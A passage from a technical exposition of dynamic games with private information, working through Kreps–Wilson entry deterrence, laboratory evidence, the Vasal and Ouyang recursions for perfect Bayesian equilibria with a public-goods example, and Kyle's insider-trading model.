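| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | enters | fights with probability 1/3 |
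| 2, after a fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | stays out with probability $1/a$ | fights with probability 1/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0.5 | stays out with probability $1/a$ | acquiesces |

The first seven entrants stay out, because the belief of 0.1 is above $0.5^4$. Nobody learns anything during these periods, since the monopolist acts only when an entrant enters. The entrant with four left stays out even though a weak monopolist might give in, because it expects a fight with probability 0.8, which is too high for entry to be worthwhile.

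With three entrants left, the threshold is 0.125 and the next entrant enters. The monopolist fights with probability $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac13=0.4$. If it acquiesces, the last two entrants enter as well. If it fights, the belief rises to $0.1/0.4=0.25$, exactly the threshold for the second-to-last entrant. If that entrant stays out, the belief remains 0.25, which is too low to deter the last one.

A weak monopolist earns $7a$ from the entrants who stay out and on average nothing from the last three. Without private types it would have earned nothing. Even at a much smaller prior of one in a thousand, all but the last nine entrants stay out. Kreps and Wilson point out that the limiting payoff is therefore discontinuous in the prior. As the number of entrants grows, the weak monopolist's average payoff per entrant approaches $a$ for any positive prior, but it is 0 if the prior is 0.

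### An indifferent entrant and its predecessor

Unlike the Bellman equation, this calculation requires care in how ties are broken. A lone decision maker who is indifferent between two actions can choose either, because both have the same value and the choice affects nobody else's payoff, so any fixed rule can break the tie. Here, a fixed rule would leave the previous period without a solution.

Suppose $a=2$, an entrant enters with three entrants left, and the table for two left already specifies that an indifferent entrant enters. The weak monopolist earns $-1$ from a fight that raises the belief to 0.25 or less, and at least 1 from a fight that raises it higher. If entrants expect the weak monopolist to fight with probability 1/3 or more, the belief doesn't get above 0.25, so it shouldn't fight. If they expect a probability below 1/3, the belief does get above 0.25, so it should fight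 for certain. Whatever probability entrants expect, the weak monopolist does better by choosing a different one.

The opposite rule also fails. If an indifferent entrant stays out, a belief of 0.25 is enough to deter it. Fighting is then strictly better when the expected probability of fighting is at most 1/3, and strictly worse when it is higher.

The entrant must stay out half the time, which makes the fight worth $-1+\tfrac12\times2=0$, the same as acquiescing. The entrant has no reason of its own to choose this proportion, which is fixed by the monopolist's indifference one period earlier. The probability of staying out, $1/a$, therefore depends only on the monopolist's payoffs, while the entrant's threshold, $b^n$, depends only on the entrants' payoffs.

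So the backward pass has to keep the whole range of values from 0 to $a$ at the threshold belief and leave the choice among them to the preceding period. In the warranty game, by contrast, the indifferent buyer and the seller were in the same period.

Sometimes no earlier period requires a particular selection. If the prior is exactly 0.125, the entrant with three periods left is indifferent even though there has been no fight, and Kreps and Wilson note that any probability of entry then works. But if $a$ is less than 1, different histories can require different play at the same belief, and they report that no equilibrium of this kind exists in which entrants' play depends only on the belief. They call themselves "lucky" that the belief is a sufficient statistic when $a$ exceeds 1.

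### Smoothing out the tie

The trouble at the threshold arises because the monopolist's value jumps from 0 to $a$ or more. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) removes the jump by giving both sides a continuous range of types. Each entrant privately knows what it could earn elsewhere, so the chance of entry falls gradually as the monopolist's reputation improves. The monopolist privately knows how much it loses from a fight, with higher types losing less, and entrants also allow a small probability that it fights automatically.

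In each period, the monopolist fights if its type is above some cutoff, and its reputation is the highest cutoff it has passed so far. Suppose entrants conclude from a fight that the type is at least $x$. The higher $x$ is, the fewer of them will enter later, and the more types gain from fighting. The lowest type willing to fight therefore falls as $x$ rises, so only one value of $x$ equals that lowest type and makes the entrants' conclusion correct. Each period still requires solving a fixed-point equation, but it has a single solution and nobody has to randomise. Milgrom and Roberts stress that they have "derived, not assumed" that play depends on the past only through reputation. This claim is trivially true once no markets are left, and they show that if it holds for the later periods, it also holds one period earlier.

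Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, keep two types but add noisy public news about the monopolist after each period. A weak monopolist still randomises at low beliefs, and the entrant's cutoff is still $b$ times the belief that a fight produces. But the news then moves the belief by a random amount, so the probability that it lands exactly on the next entrant's cutoff is zero. An indifferent entrant's choice therefore no longer affects the monopolist's expected payoff. The backward pass can assign any value at the cutoff, and the cutoffs are unique even when a fight costs more than one deterred entrant is worth.

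The news also changes the outcome, because on average it lowers the belief about a weak monopolist, so the reputation gained by fighting fades. Dilmé and Kolb find that full deterrence, in which the first entrant's cutoff falls to zero as the number of entrants grows, occurs only if the cost of a fight is at or below a certain limit. That limit is what a weak monopolist who starts from a very low belief can expect to earn after a fight, before the news brings the belief back down to the entrants' cutoff. The limit stays finite even if the monopolist is almost perfectly patient. In their numerical example, a fight costs five times the gain from one deterred entrant, and the first entrant enters if the prior is low enough, no matter how many others follow.

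### Moves that nobody expected

With ten entrants left and a belief of 0.1, both types would fight, so Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe if the monopolist acquiesces. Kreps and Wilson set the belief to 0 after any acquiescence and keep it there. With five entrants left, for example, any belief below 1/16 would also work, because the next entrant would still enter.

The convention of Vasal and colleagues requires leaving the belief at 0.1, which would not work here because the next entrant would stay out even if the monopolist acquiesced. A weak monopolist could therefore save the cost of the fight without drawing in the next entrant.

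Other off-path beliefs support a different equilibrium. Suppose two entrants remain, with $b=0.5$ and a belief of 2/3. The first enters, and both types of monopolist acquiesce. The belief stays at 2/3, so the last entrant stays out. The tough monopolist doesn't fight because the last entrant would lower the belief to 1/4 after a fight and enter. Bayes' rule allows this, and the last entrant's play depends only on the belief. Kreps and Wilson exclude this equilibrium by requiring that replacing an acquiescence with a fight never lowers the belief. Under that condition, and unless the prior lies exactly on a threshold, every sequential equilibrium (a somewhat stricter form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium) leads to the same play as their equilibrium.

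### What people do in the laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had students play this game with four or eight entrants and a one-third chance of a tough monopolist. A weak monopolist earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it acquiesced to entry and 70 if it fought. In the units used above, $a$ is $140/90$, so an indifferent entrant should enter with probability $1-90/140$, or about 36 percent.

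In theory, with eight entrants, the first three should stay out, and a weak monopolist should fight any of them who enter. Instead, the vast majority of first entrants entered, and most weak monopolists gave in to them. Later entrants who hadn't yet seen the monopolist back down came closer to the predicted 36 percent. Weak monopolists went on fighting until the next-to-last period, longer than the theory predicts. Whether there were four or eight entrants made little difference. Practice helped somewhat, but even in the fourth repetition, weak monopolists facing eight entrants gave in to the first one about half the time. Some of them explained afterwards that 160 is more than 70, but this compares the payoffs for only a single period.

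When there was only one entrant, weak monopolists chose to fight just 8 percent of the time, so the students weren't fighting for the sake of it. Evidently they understood that a reputation was worth something but didn't calculate its value by backward induction.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, also observed weak monopolists fighting early entrants in an eight-period game. This happened even in sessions with no tough monopolists, where Selten's argument predicts no fighting at all. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, suggest a possible explanation from a related game in which borrowers can build a reputation for repaying loans. Play was roughly as predicted if subjects had a "homemade prior" of about 17 percent that a borrower would repay even when its payoffs favored defaulting. In the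 ten-entrant example, a prior of 0.17 would deter all but the last two entrants. Homemade priors can't fully explain these results, though, since Jung and colleagues also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models.

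## How does the recursion work when several players signal at once?

In the entry game, only the monopolist's moves revealed anything about its type, so each period had one belief to update and one probability to find. If every player has a private type, there is a belief about each player, and all the beliefs can change at once. How much a power supplier wants to reveal about its cost may depend on how much its rivals reveal in the same period. It also depends on what the supplier would have done with a different cost, because that determines what its bid reveals. Each step of the recursion therefore has to solve for the strategies of all players and types together.

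### The backward and forward passes

Vasal and colleagues do this one belief at a time. Their algorithm applies to the model with independent types and public actions, where the public belief $\pi$ consists of a separate belief $\pi^i$ about each player $i$. The backward pass starts after the last period $T$, when there is nothing left to earn:

$$V^i_{T+1}(\pi,x^i)=0\quad\text{for every player } i,\ \text{belief } \pi \text{ and type } x^i .$$

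It then moves to period $T$, period $T-1$ and so on. In each period $t$, and for each belief $\pi$, the algorithm looks for a list of prescriptions $\tilde\gamma$, one per player. Suppose everyone expects $\tilde\gamma$. If player $i$ has type $x^i$ and takes action $a^i$, the player's expected payoff from now on is

$$U^i_t(a^i,x^i)=\sum_{x^{-i},\,a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(x^{-i})\,\tilde\gamma^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid x^{-i})\Big[R^i_t(x,a)+\sum_{x'}Q^i(x'\mid x^i,a)\,V^i_{t+1}\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a),x'\big)\Big].$$

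The superscript $-i$ stands for all players except $i$, so the first two factors are the probabilities of the rivals' types and actions. The bracket adds this period's payoff to the value of the next period, which starts from the belief $F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a)$. $F$ applies Bayes' rule to the belief about each player and then allows for changes of type, as in the example of the power supplier.

The prescriptions solve the period if every type of every player uses only its best actions:

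$$\tilde\gamma^i(\cdot\mid x^i)\in\arg\max_{\gamma}\sum_{a^i}\gamma(a^i)\,U^i_t(a^i,x^i)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } x^i .$$

This is a fixed-point equation, because $U^i_t$ depends on $\tilde\gamma$. With two players, two types and two actions, it has four unknown probabilities at each pair of beliefs. The algorithm stores a solution in a table as $\theta_t[\pi]$ and sets $V^i_t(\pi,x^i)$ to the largest value of $U^i_t(a^i,x^i)$ over actions $a^i$. Repeating this for all beliefs gives the values needed for period $t-1$.

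The forward pass uses the table to generate play. It starts from the prior, $\mu_1$. In period $t$, every player looks up the entry $\theta_t[\mu_t]$ and follows the part of it that applies to their own type. After the actions $a_t$, everyone moves to the belief

$$\mu_{t+1}=F\big(\mu_t,\theta_t[\mu_t],a_t\big)$$

and looks up the next entry. This defines what players do after every public history, including histories that never occur in equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues prove that the resulting strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, provided that the stage equation has a solution at each belief.

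### A deviator cannot change how others read an action

In an ordinary Bayesian game, a player's payoff from an action depends on what the other players do. Here it also depends on what the others expected the player to do, since $\tilde\gamma^i$ appears in the belief update. A player who deviates changes the action others see, but the others still interpret it using $\tilde\gamma^i$. The stage equation therefore maximises over $\gamma$ while keeping the $\tilde\gamma$ in the update fixed, then requires the two to agree.

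The belief update must use the strategy that others expect from a player, even if the player deviates from it, because they can't see the deviation. In the warranty game, suppose instead that the buyer's belief followed the actual probability $y$ that a bad seller offers a warranty. The best choice of $y$ would then be just below 1/2. At $y=0.49$, for example, a warranty would raise the belief that the product is good to 0.671, the buyer would always buy, and a bad seller would earn 0.49 on average instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0. But if the buyer expects 0.49 and buys, a bad seller gains 1 from each warranty and should always offer one. A seller can earn 0.49 only by publicly committing to a rule, for instance by leaving the decision to a machine that buyers can inspect.

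Keeping the update fixed also gives each player a Markov decision problem, which can be solved with the Bellman equation. If all the other players follow the table, player $i$'s state is the public belief and player $i$'s own type. The belief determines the probabilities of the rivals' actions and, together with everyone's actions, the next belief. Player $i$'s next type depends only on the current type and the actions. Earlier events have no further effect, so player $i$ has a best reply that uses only the current state. If the update instead followed player $i$'s own choice of prescription, the next belief would depend on more than the action taken, and player $i$ would no longer face a Markov decision problem in which the choices are actions.

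A deviation distorts only the public belief about the deviator, as with the supplier who secretly always bids high, so a proof by backward induction is possible. Suppose that nobody can gain by deviating from the table from period $t+1$ on. Then a player who deviates in period $t$ can't get more than $V^i_{t+1}$ afterwards, and by the stage equation no action in period $t$ does better when followed by $V^i_{t+1}$. So nobody can gain by deviating from period $t$ on either, even with a strategy that uses the whole history.

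### Who contributes in the last period?

Vasal and colleagues apply the algorithm to a game with two players and two periods. In each period, both players decide simultaneously whether to contribute to a public good. If at least one contributes, both receive 1. Contributing costs either 0.2 or 1.2. Each player's cost is high with probability 0.1, stays the same in both periods, and is known only to that player. After the first period, both players see who contributed. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the public beliefs that players 1 and 2, respectively, have high costs.

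In the second period, a high-cost player never contributes, because it would mean paying 1.2 for a benefit of 1. A low-cost player who contributes gets 0.8 for certain. Not contributing yields 1 if the other player contributes and 0 otherwise, so a low-cost player prefers not to contribute only if the other contributes with probability above 0.8. If low-cost players always contribute, player 2 expects player 1 to contribute with probability $1-\pi^1$, so a low-cost player 2 prefers not to contribute when $\pi^1$ is below 0.2. The table gives the solution that Vasal and colleagues use for the second period and the resulting values for player 1, leaving out beliefs of exactly 0.2.

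| Beliefs | Low-cost player 1 contributes with probability | Low-cost player 2 contributes with probability | Value to player 1 if low-cost | Value to player 1 if high-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.2 | $0.8/(1-\pi^1)$ | $0.8/(1-\pi^2)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $\pi^1$ below 0.2, $\pi^2$ above | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $\pi^1$ above 0.2, $\pi^2$ below | 0 | 1 | $1-\pi^2$ | $1-\pi^2$ |
| Both above 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | $1-\pi^2$ |

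When only one player is likely enough to have a low cost, that player has to contribute and the other free-rides. A low-cost player therefore has a reason to appear to have a high cost. For example, if player 2 is known to have a low cost, a low-cost player 1 gets a payoff of 1 when $\pi^1$ is above 0.2 but only 0.8 when it is below.

Each entry outside the first row is the only solution at those beliefs. When both beliefs are below 0.2, there are two other solutions, in which one player contributes whenever their cost is low and the other never contributes.

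### Revealing a low cost in the first period

The first period starts with both beliefs at 0.1. If there were no second period, a low-cost player would contribute with probability $0.8/0.9=0.889$ in the symmetric solution. With a second period, contributing also reveals that the player's cost is low.

Full revelation by both players isn't an equilibrium, because low-cost players would rather hide their type. Suppose both players were expected to contribute whenever their costs are low, so that both costs were public by the second period. A low-cost player who contributes gets 0.8 in each period, a total of 1.6. A low-cost player who doesn't contribute in the first period makes the other player believe their cost is high. With probability 0.9, the other player has a low cost and contributes in both periods, which yields 2. With probability 0.1, the other player has a high cost, and the low-cost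 player gets nothing in the first period and 0.8 in the second. The average is 1.88, which is more than the 1.6 from contributing.

In equilibrium, one player can reveal their type while the other does not. Suppose player 1 never contributes in the first period and player 2 contributes only if their cost is low. Player 1's behaviour then reveals nothing, so $\pi^1$ remains 0.1. Vasal and colleagues also leave this belief unchanged if player 1 unexpectedly contributes. The belief about player 2 falls to 0 if they contribute and rises to 1 if they don't. In the table below, each sum adds the first-period payoff to the value of the second period.

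| Player | Contribute in period 1 | Don't contribute in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, low cost | $0.8+0.8=1.6$ | $0.9+0.8=1.7$ |
| Player 1, high cost | $-0.2+0.72=0.52$ | $0.9+0.72=1.62$ |
| Player 2, low cost | $0.8+0.8=1.6$ | $0+0.9=0.9$ |
| Player 2, high cost | $-0.2+0.8=0.6$ | $0+0.9=0.9$ |

The better choice in each row is the expected one, so this is an equilibrium. If a low-cost player 2 didn't contribute, player 1 would take this as a sign of high costs and contribute in the second period with probability 0.9. That would raise player 2's second-period payoff from 0.8 to 0.9, but player 2 would lose 0.8 in the first period, when player 1 contributes nothing. If the belief update took the deviation into account, the belief would stay at 0.1 and player 2's second-period payoff would be calculated incorrectly as 0.8.

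There is a second equilibrium with the roles reversed. Vasal and colleagues also give a symmetric one, in which each player randomises if their cost is low and never contributes if it is high. To find it, let $c$ be the probability that the other player contributes in the first period, counting both types. Assume for now that if a player doesn't contribute, the belief that their cost is high is above 0.2.

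A low-cost player who contributes then gets 0.8 in each period, or 1.6. A low-cost player who doesn't gets 2 if the other contributes, because the other, now known to have a low cost, has to contribute again. If nobody contributes, both beliefs are above 0.2 and a low-cost player gets 0.8 in the second period. To be indifferent, the player needs

$$1.6=2c+0.8(1-c),$$

so $c=2/3$. Only low-cost players contribute, and they make up 0.9 of the total, so each contributes with probability $(2/3)/0.9=0.741$. By Bayes' rule, the belief that a player has a high cost after no contribution is

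$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times(1-0.741)}=0.3 .$$

This belief is above 0.2, as assumed. The formula printed by Vasal and colleagues gives 0.13, which contradicts Bayes' rule and would also break the equilibrium, because it is too low to secure a free ride in the second period. A high-cost player does better by not contributing, with an expected payoff of 1.57 rather than 0.33.

Low-cost players want to appear high-cost, which reduces their probability of contributing from 0.889 to 0.741. The stage equation is awkward to solve because finding $c$ requires knowing whether the later belief will be above 0.2, and that belief depends on $c$. Vasal and colleagues suggest sorting the possible solutions by whether each of the four probabilities is 0, 1 or something in between, which gives 81 cases. In 16 of them nobody randomises, so it is enough to check inequalities, as in the equilibrium where only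 player 2 reveals their type. The symmetric equilibrium is among the 24 cases with two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The first-period equilibrium also depends on which second-period solution the table contains. Suppose that when both beliefs are below 0.2, the table has a low-cost player 1 contribute for certain and player 2 not contribute. If both players contribute in the first period, player 2 can then free-ride in the second. This makes contributing in the first period more attractive to player 2, so player 1 has to contribute more often in that period to keep a low-cost player 2 indifferent. In the equilibrium where both low-cost players randomise, player 1 now contributes with probability 0.889 and player 2 with probability 0.741. A low-cost player 2 expects 1.76 instead of 1.6, while a low-cost player 1 still gets 1.6.

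### Choosing the interpretation first

Ouyang and colleagues arrange the same calculation differently. They start with a rule for interpreting actions, which specifies the next public belief for each current belief and combination of actions. Given this rule and the next period's values, the current period is an ordinary Bayesian game. A solution requires that the prescriptions be an equilibrium of this game and that the rule agree with Bayes' rule applied to those prescriptions.

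The second condition matters in the public-goods game. Suppose the rule treats a contribution in the first period as proof of a low cost and no contribution as proof of a high cost. The first-period game still has an equilibrium in which low-cost players contribute with probability 0.741, because all beliefs above 0.2 that a player has a high cost give a low-cost player the same payoffs. But Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.3 after no contribution, not 1, so this rule and these prescriptions don't form a solution. With a rule that gives 0.3, the prescriptions stay the same and both conditions hold.

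Where Bayes' rule applies, the two conditions together amount to the stage equation of Vasal and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues allow more freedom after unexpected actions, and their public state also includes any publicly observed physical state and the belief that people would hold if actions revealed nothing about types. They compare the work at each belief to finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-period game, so the recursion replaces one long problem with many short ones. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, but Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) report a counterexample in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*.

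Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a game in which two devices share a channel for two periods. Each device can store one packet, and only that device knows whether it has one. If exactly one device transmits, its packet gets through and both devices earn 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and stay in storage. A new packet arrives at each device with probability 1/2, and a device whose storage is still full has to drop the new packet, with a penalty of 2.

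In the last period, a device with a packet is indifferent if the other transmits with probability 2/3. In the solution that Ouyang and colleagues use, both devices transmit if the public belief that each has a packet is below 2/3. If the belief is above 2/3 for only one device, that device transmits and the other waits. If it is above 2/3 for both, they randomise. A device with a packet therefore wants the other to think it has one, since the other may then wait. A small change in this belief can make the device's value jump. For example, if the other device has a packet with probability 1/2, the first device's value is 0 when the belief about it is just below 2/3 and 1 when it is just above.

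Suppose that both beliefs are 1/2 in the first period and that devices are expected to transmit whenever they have a packet. Silence then means that the device had no packet, and because a new one may have arrived, the next belief is again 1/2. The belief is also 1/2 after a successful transmission, and after a collision both beliefs are 1. A device with a packet expects about $-0.04$ over the two periods if it transmits and $-0.5$ if it waits, so transmitting is an equilibrium. A device that waited would certainly have a packet in the second period, but the other device would still put the probability at 1/2.

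### Games without a last period

If the game never ends, there is no last period from which to start. Suppose instead that payoffs and transition probabilities stay the same over time and that players discount the next period by a factor $\delta$ below 1. Vasal and colleagues then look for a single table $\theta$ and a single value function for each player that satisfy

$$V^i(\pi,x^i)=\max_{a^i}\ \mathbb E\Big[R^i(X,A)+\delta\,V^i\big(F(\pi,\theta[\pi],A),X'^i\big)\ \Big|\ \pi,x^i,a^i\Big],$$

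where $X'^i$ is player $i$'s next type, the rivals follow $\theta[\pi]$, and $\theta[\pi]$ gives player $i$ only actions that attain the maximum. The values and the prescriptions are now both unknown, and one has to find them for all beliefs together. The table is the same in every period, but behaviour can still change over time as the belief moves.

For a lone decision maker, the corresponding equation is easier to solve. One can put any guess for the value function on the right-hand side, compute the left-hand side, and repeat with the result. If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the results differ by at most $\delta\varepsilon$, because when each option's value changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon$, so does the value of the best option. The differences shrink at every step, so all guesses lead to the same answer. Mathematicians call such a step a *contraction*.

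This argument fails in the game because the step involves solving a fixed-point equation for several players, and a small change in payoffs can change their behaviour abruptly. In a single period of the public-goods game with beliefs of 0.21 about player 1 and 0.3 about player 2, both low-cost players contribute, and a high-cost player 1 gets 0.7. Suppose a public record of contributions now makes not contributing worth 0.02 more in later periods. A low-cost player 2 compares 0.8 from contributing with $0.79+0.02=0.81$ from not contributing, and stops. A high-cost player 1 is left with 0.02. Each version has only one equilibrium, so no choice among equilibria could have prevented the drop. A change of 0.02 in future payoffs has changed a current value by 0.68. (Such jumps also occur in games without private types.)

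Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, give another proof that a solution of the equation gives an equilibrium. They take a bounded solution $V$ and consider a game that stops after $T$ periods, when each player receives a final payoff equal to $V$ at the belief and type reached. Starting the backward pass from these payoffs gives $V$ again in every period. The result for finite games then shows that nobody can gain by deviating from the table.

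The infinite game differs from this finite one only after period $T$, and discounting lets us make that difference as small as we like by choosing a large enough $T$. With a discount factor of 0.95, payoffs after period 100 are weighted below 0.006. A profitable deviation in the infinite game would therefore also be profitable in a finite game with a large enough $T$, which is impossible. The proof shows that any bounded solution is an equilibrium, but not that a solution exists or how to find one.

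*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* considers infinite games in which strategies don't affect the public belief, so there is no signalling.

Even then, as noted in this 2026 paper, there are uncountably many possible beliefs, although there are only finitely many states, actions and observations. A computer therefore can't go through the beliefs one by one, with or without signalling.

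### Taking turns

For the infinite version of the public-goods game, Sinha and Anastasopoulos solve the equation numerically on a grid of possible belief pairs. They keep the costs of 0.2 and 1.2 and use discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. When the discount factor is 0, players ignore the future and behave as in the last period of the two-period game.

When future payoffs matter, low-cost players hide their type more often. If others believe that a low-cost player has a high cost, that player refuses to contribute at a wider range of beliefs about the other player, hoping the other will contribute instead.

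High-cost players, however, begin to contribute at some beliefs, even though they lose 0.2 each time. They do so when the other player probably has a high cost too but believes theirs is low. Two high-cost players get nothing if neither ever contributes. If they take turns, each loses 0.2 in one period and gains 1 in the next, an average of 0.4 per period.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos compare the equilibrium values at a discount factor of 0.95 with two benchmarks for players with equal costs $x$. With full coordination, exactly one player contributes in each period, and each player averages $1-x/2$. Without coordination, each contributes independently with the same probability $p$, and the average payoff is $p(1-x)+p(1-p)$. The best choice of $p$ raises this to $(1-x/2)^2$.

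| Player's cost | No coordination | Equilibrium, over all beliefs | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 to 0.395 | 0.4 |

The equilibrium values are per-period averages, and for both types they are close to the full-coordination benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks are for two players with the same cost, while in the equilibrium the other player may have either cost.

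In simulations at the same discount factor, the players learned each other's costs within a few rounds from almost all starting beliefs, even wrong ones. So although low-cost players sometimes try to mislead, they don't succeed for long in this equilibrium.

Players can also stop learning about each other early. *A Framework for Studying Decentralized Bayesian Learning with Strategic Agents* (Vasal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) extends the algorithm to players who observe their own types only through noisy signals, like a wind-power firm that discovers its true production cost over time. In the paper's example, players repeatedly decide whether to invest, based on their estimates of everyone's types. With probability 1, the public belief eventually reaches a region where actions no longer depend on private information. From then on, actions reveal nothing new, so players' estimates of each other's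 types stay fixed, even though each player goes on to learn their own type perfectly.

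## How do normally distributed types reduce the belief to a mean and a variance?

In the public-goods game, each cost had two possible values, so the belief about a player was a single number. If a type can take any value, as the worth of a company can, the belief is a probability curve, and a table can't have an entry for every curve. A normal distribution is easier to handle because its mean and variance describe it completely. The belief stays normal if types are normal and players use linear strategies, and linear strategies are best replies when payoffs are quadratic.

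### Why the belief stays normal

Suppose the public belief about a type $v$ is normal with mean $p$ and variance $\Sigma$. Everyone expects the player to choose the action $\beta(v-p)$, but others see only $z=\beta(v-p)+u$, where $u$ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the new density of $v$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(v-p)^2}{2\Sigma}\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{(z-\beta(v-p))^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

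The exponents add up to a quadratic function of $v$, so the new belief is also normal. Its mean is $p+\lambda z$ and its variance is $(1-\lambda\beta)\Sigma$, where

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\Sigma}{\beta^2\Sigma+\sigma^2}.$$

The mean depends on what others observe, but the variance depends only on the slope $\beta$ they expect. So others know in advance how uncertain they will be after each period.

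A nonlinear strategy would make the updated belief non-normal. Suppose the player buys one share if $v$ is above $p$ and sells one otherwise, and the noise has variance 1. An observed total of $z=1$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely if $v$ is above $p$ as if it is below. The updated density of $v$ jumps by that factor at $p$, so a mean and a variance are no longer enough to describe it.

Quadratic payoffs keep each player's best action linear in what the player knows, because a quadratic function has a linear derivative and an expectation that depends only on means, variances and covariances.

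### An insider and the market

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) uses this structure to model an insider who knows what an asset will be worth. The value $v$ is normal with mean $p_0$ and variance $\Sigma_0$. In each of $N$ trading rounds, the insider orders $x_n$ shares, and noise traders order a random amount $u_n$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of $v$. Market makers see only the total, $z_n=x_n+u_n$, and fill it at a price equal to the expected value of $v$ given the totals so far. They therefore break even on average, as they would if at least two of them competed for the orders.

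The price $p_n$ is thus the mean of the public belief, and $\Sigma_n$ is its variance after round $n$. In a linear equilibrium,

$$x_n=\beta_n(v-p_{n-1}),\qquad p_n=p_{n-1}+\lambda_n z_n .$$

The coefficient $\lambda_n$ is the price impact, the amount by which one more share ordered raises the price.

To work backward, suppose that after round $n$ the insider expects to earn $\alpha_n(v-p_n)^2+\delta_n$ in the remaining rounds. After the last round both coefficients are zero. Write $m=v-p_{n-1}$ for the mispricing before round $n$. An insider who orders $x$ shares then expects a total of

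$$(m-\lambda_n x)\,x+\alpha_n\big[(m-\lambda_n x)^2+\lambda_n^2\sigma^2\big]+\delta_n .$$

The first term is the profit on this order. The bracket is the expected squared mispricing that remains, including the part that noise traders cause. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives $x=\beta_n m$, and substituting this back gives the value one round earlier:

$$\beta_n=\frac{1-2\alpha_n\lambda_n}{2\lambda_n(1-\alpha_n\lambda_n)},\qquad \alpha_{n-1}=\frac{1}{4\lambda_n(1-\alpha_n\lambda_n)},\qquad \delta_{n-1}=\delta_n+\alpha_n\lambda_n^2\sigma^2 .$$

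This is a maximum only if $\lambda_n(1-\alpha_n\lambda_n)$ is positive. Otherwise the insider could make unlimited profits by pushing the price far from $v$ at a loss and then trading on the mispricing.

The market makers' side is the Bayesian update from above, which we can also write as

$$\lambda_n=\frac{\beta_n\Sigma_n}{\sigma^2},\qquad \Sigma_n=(1-\lambda_n\beta_n)\,\Sigma_{n-1}.$$

Kyle proves that these equations have exactly one solution, so there is exactly one linear equilibrium for any number of rounds. Because the noise can take any value, every total order is possible and Bayes' rule always applies.

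### Two rounds of trading

Let $\Sigma_0=1$ and let the noise have variance 1 in each round. In the last round $\alpha_2=0$, so $\beta_2=1/(2\lambda_2)$. Combining this with the Bayesian update gives

$$\lambda_2=\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_1}}{2},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Sigma_1}},\qquad \alpha_1=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\Sigma_1}} .$$

This solves the last round for every variance the first round could leave. The mean isn't needed, because the insider cares only about the difference between value and price.

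Now let $y^2$ be the share of the variance that round 1 removes, so that $\Sigma_1=1-y^2$. The Bayesian update then requires $\lambda_1\beta_1=y^2$ and $\lambda_1=y\sqrt{1-y^2}$, which makes $\alpha_1\lambda_1$ equal to $y/2$. The insider's best reply requires

$$\lambda_1\beta_1=\frac{1-2\alpha_1\lambda_1}{2(1-\alpha_1\lambda_1)}=\frac{1-y}{2-y}.$$

Setting this equal to $y^2$ gives

$$y^3-2y^2-y+1=0 ,$$

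and so $y\approx0.555$. The other roots are $-0.802$, which would make the price impact negative, and 2.247, which would remove more variance than there is.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before trading | 1 | 0.692 |
| Insider's order per unit of mispricing, $\beta_n$ | 0.667 | 1.202 |
| Price impact, $\lambda_n$ | 0.462 | 0.416 |
| Variance after trading | 0.692 | 0.346 |

The value coefficients at the start are $\alpha_0=0.749$ and $\delta_0=0.128$, so the insider's expected profit is $\alpha_0\Sigma_0+\delta_0=0.878$. Even an insider who finds the asset correctly priced at the start expects to earn 0.128, because noise traders will move the price in round 1 and create a mispricing for round 2.

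The market makers break even, so the noise traders must lose the 0.878 that the insider gains. A noise order of $u$ raises the price they pay by $\lambda_n u$, so they lose $\lambda_n\sigma^2$ per round on average, which adds up to $0.462+0.416=0.878$ over the two rounds.

With only one round, the insider would choose $\beta=1$ and reveal half of the variance. A second round makes it worth saving some information, so $\beta_1$ is only 0.667. Publicly committing to a slightly higher $\beta_1$ of 0.737 would raise the insider's expected profit to 0.880. But once market makers expected 0.737, the insider's best choice would be 0.606, so the insider would break the promise, as the warranty seller would. Kyle rules out such commitments because trading is anonymous and the incentive to cheat is strong.

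As the same total noise trading is spread over more and more rounds, the price impact becomes constant over time and the variance falls steadily to zero by the end. The insider's expected profit approaches twice that of a single auction.

### Variances run forward, values run backward

Normality reduces the belief to a mean and a variance, but beliefs and strategies still depend on each other. A lone controller with linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic costs can calculate all future variances before choosing a strategy, because they don't depend on it. One forward pass for the variances and one backward pass for the values then solve the problem. In the insider's game, $\Sigma_1$ follows from the prior and $\beta_1$, while $\alpha_1$ follows from the end of the game and $\Sigma_1$. The best $\beta_1$ depends on $\alpha_1$, so each pass depends on the other's results.

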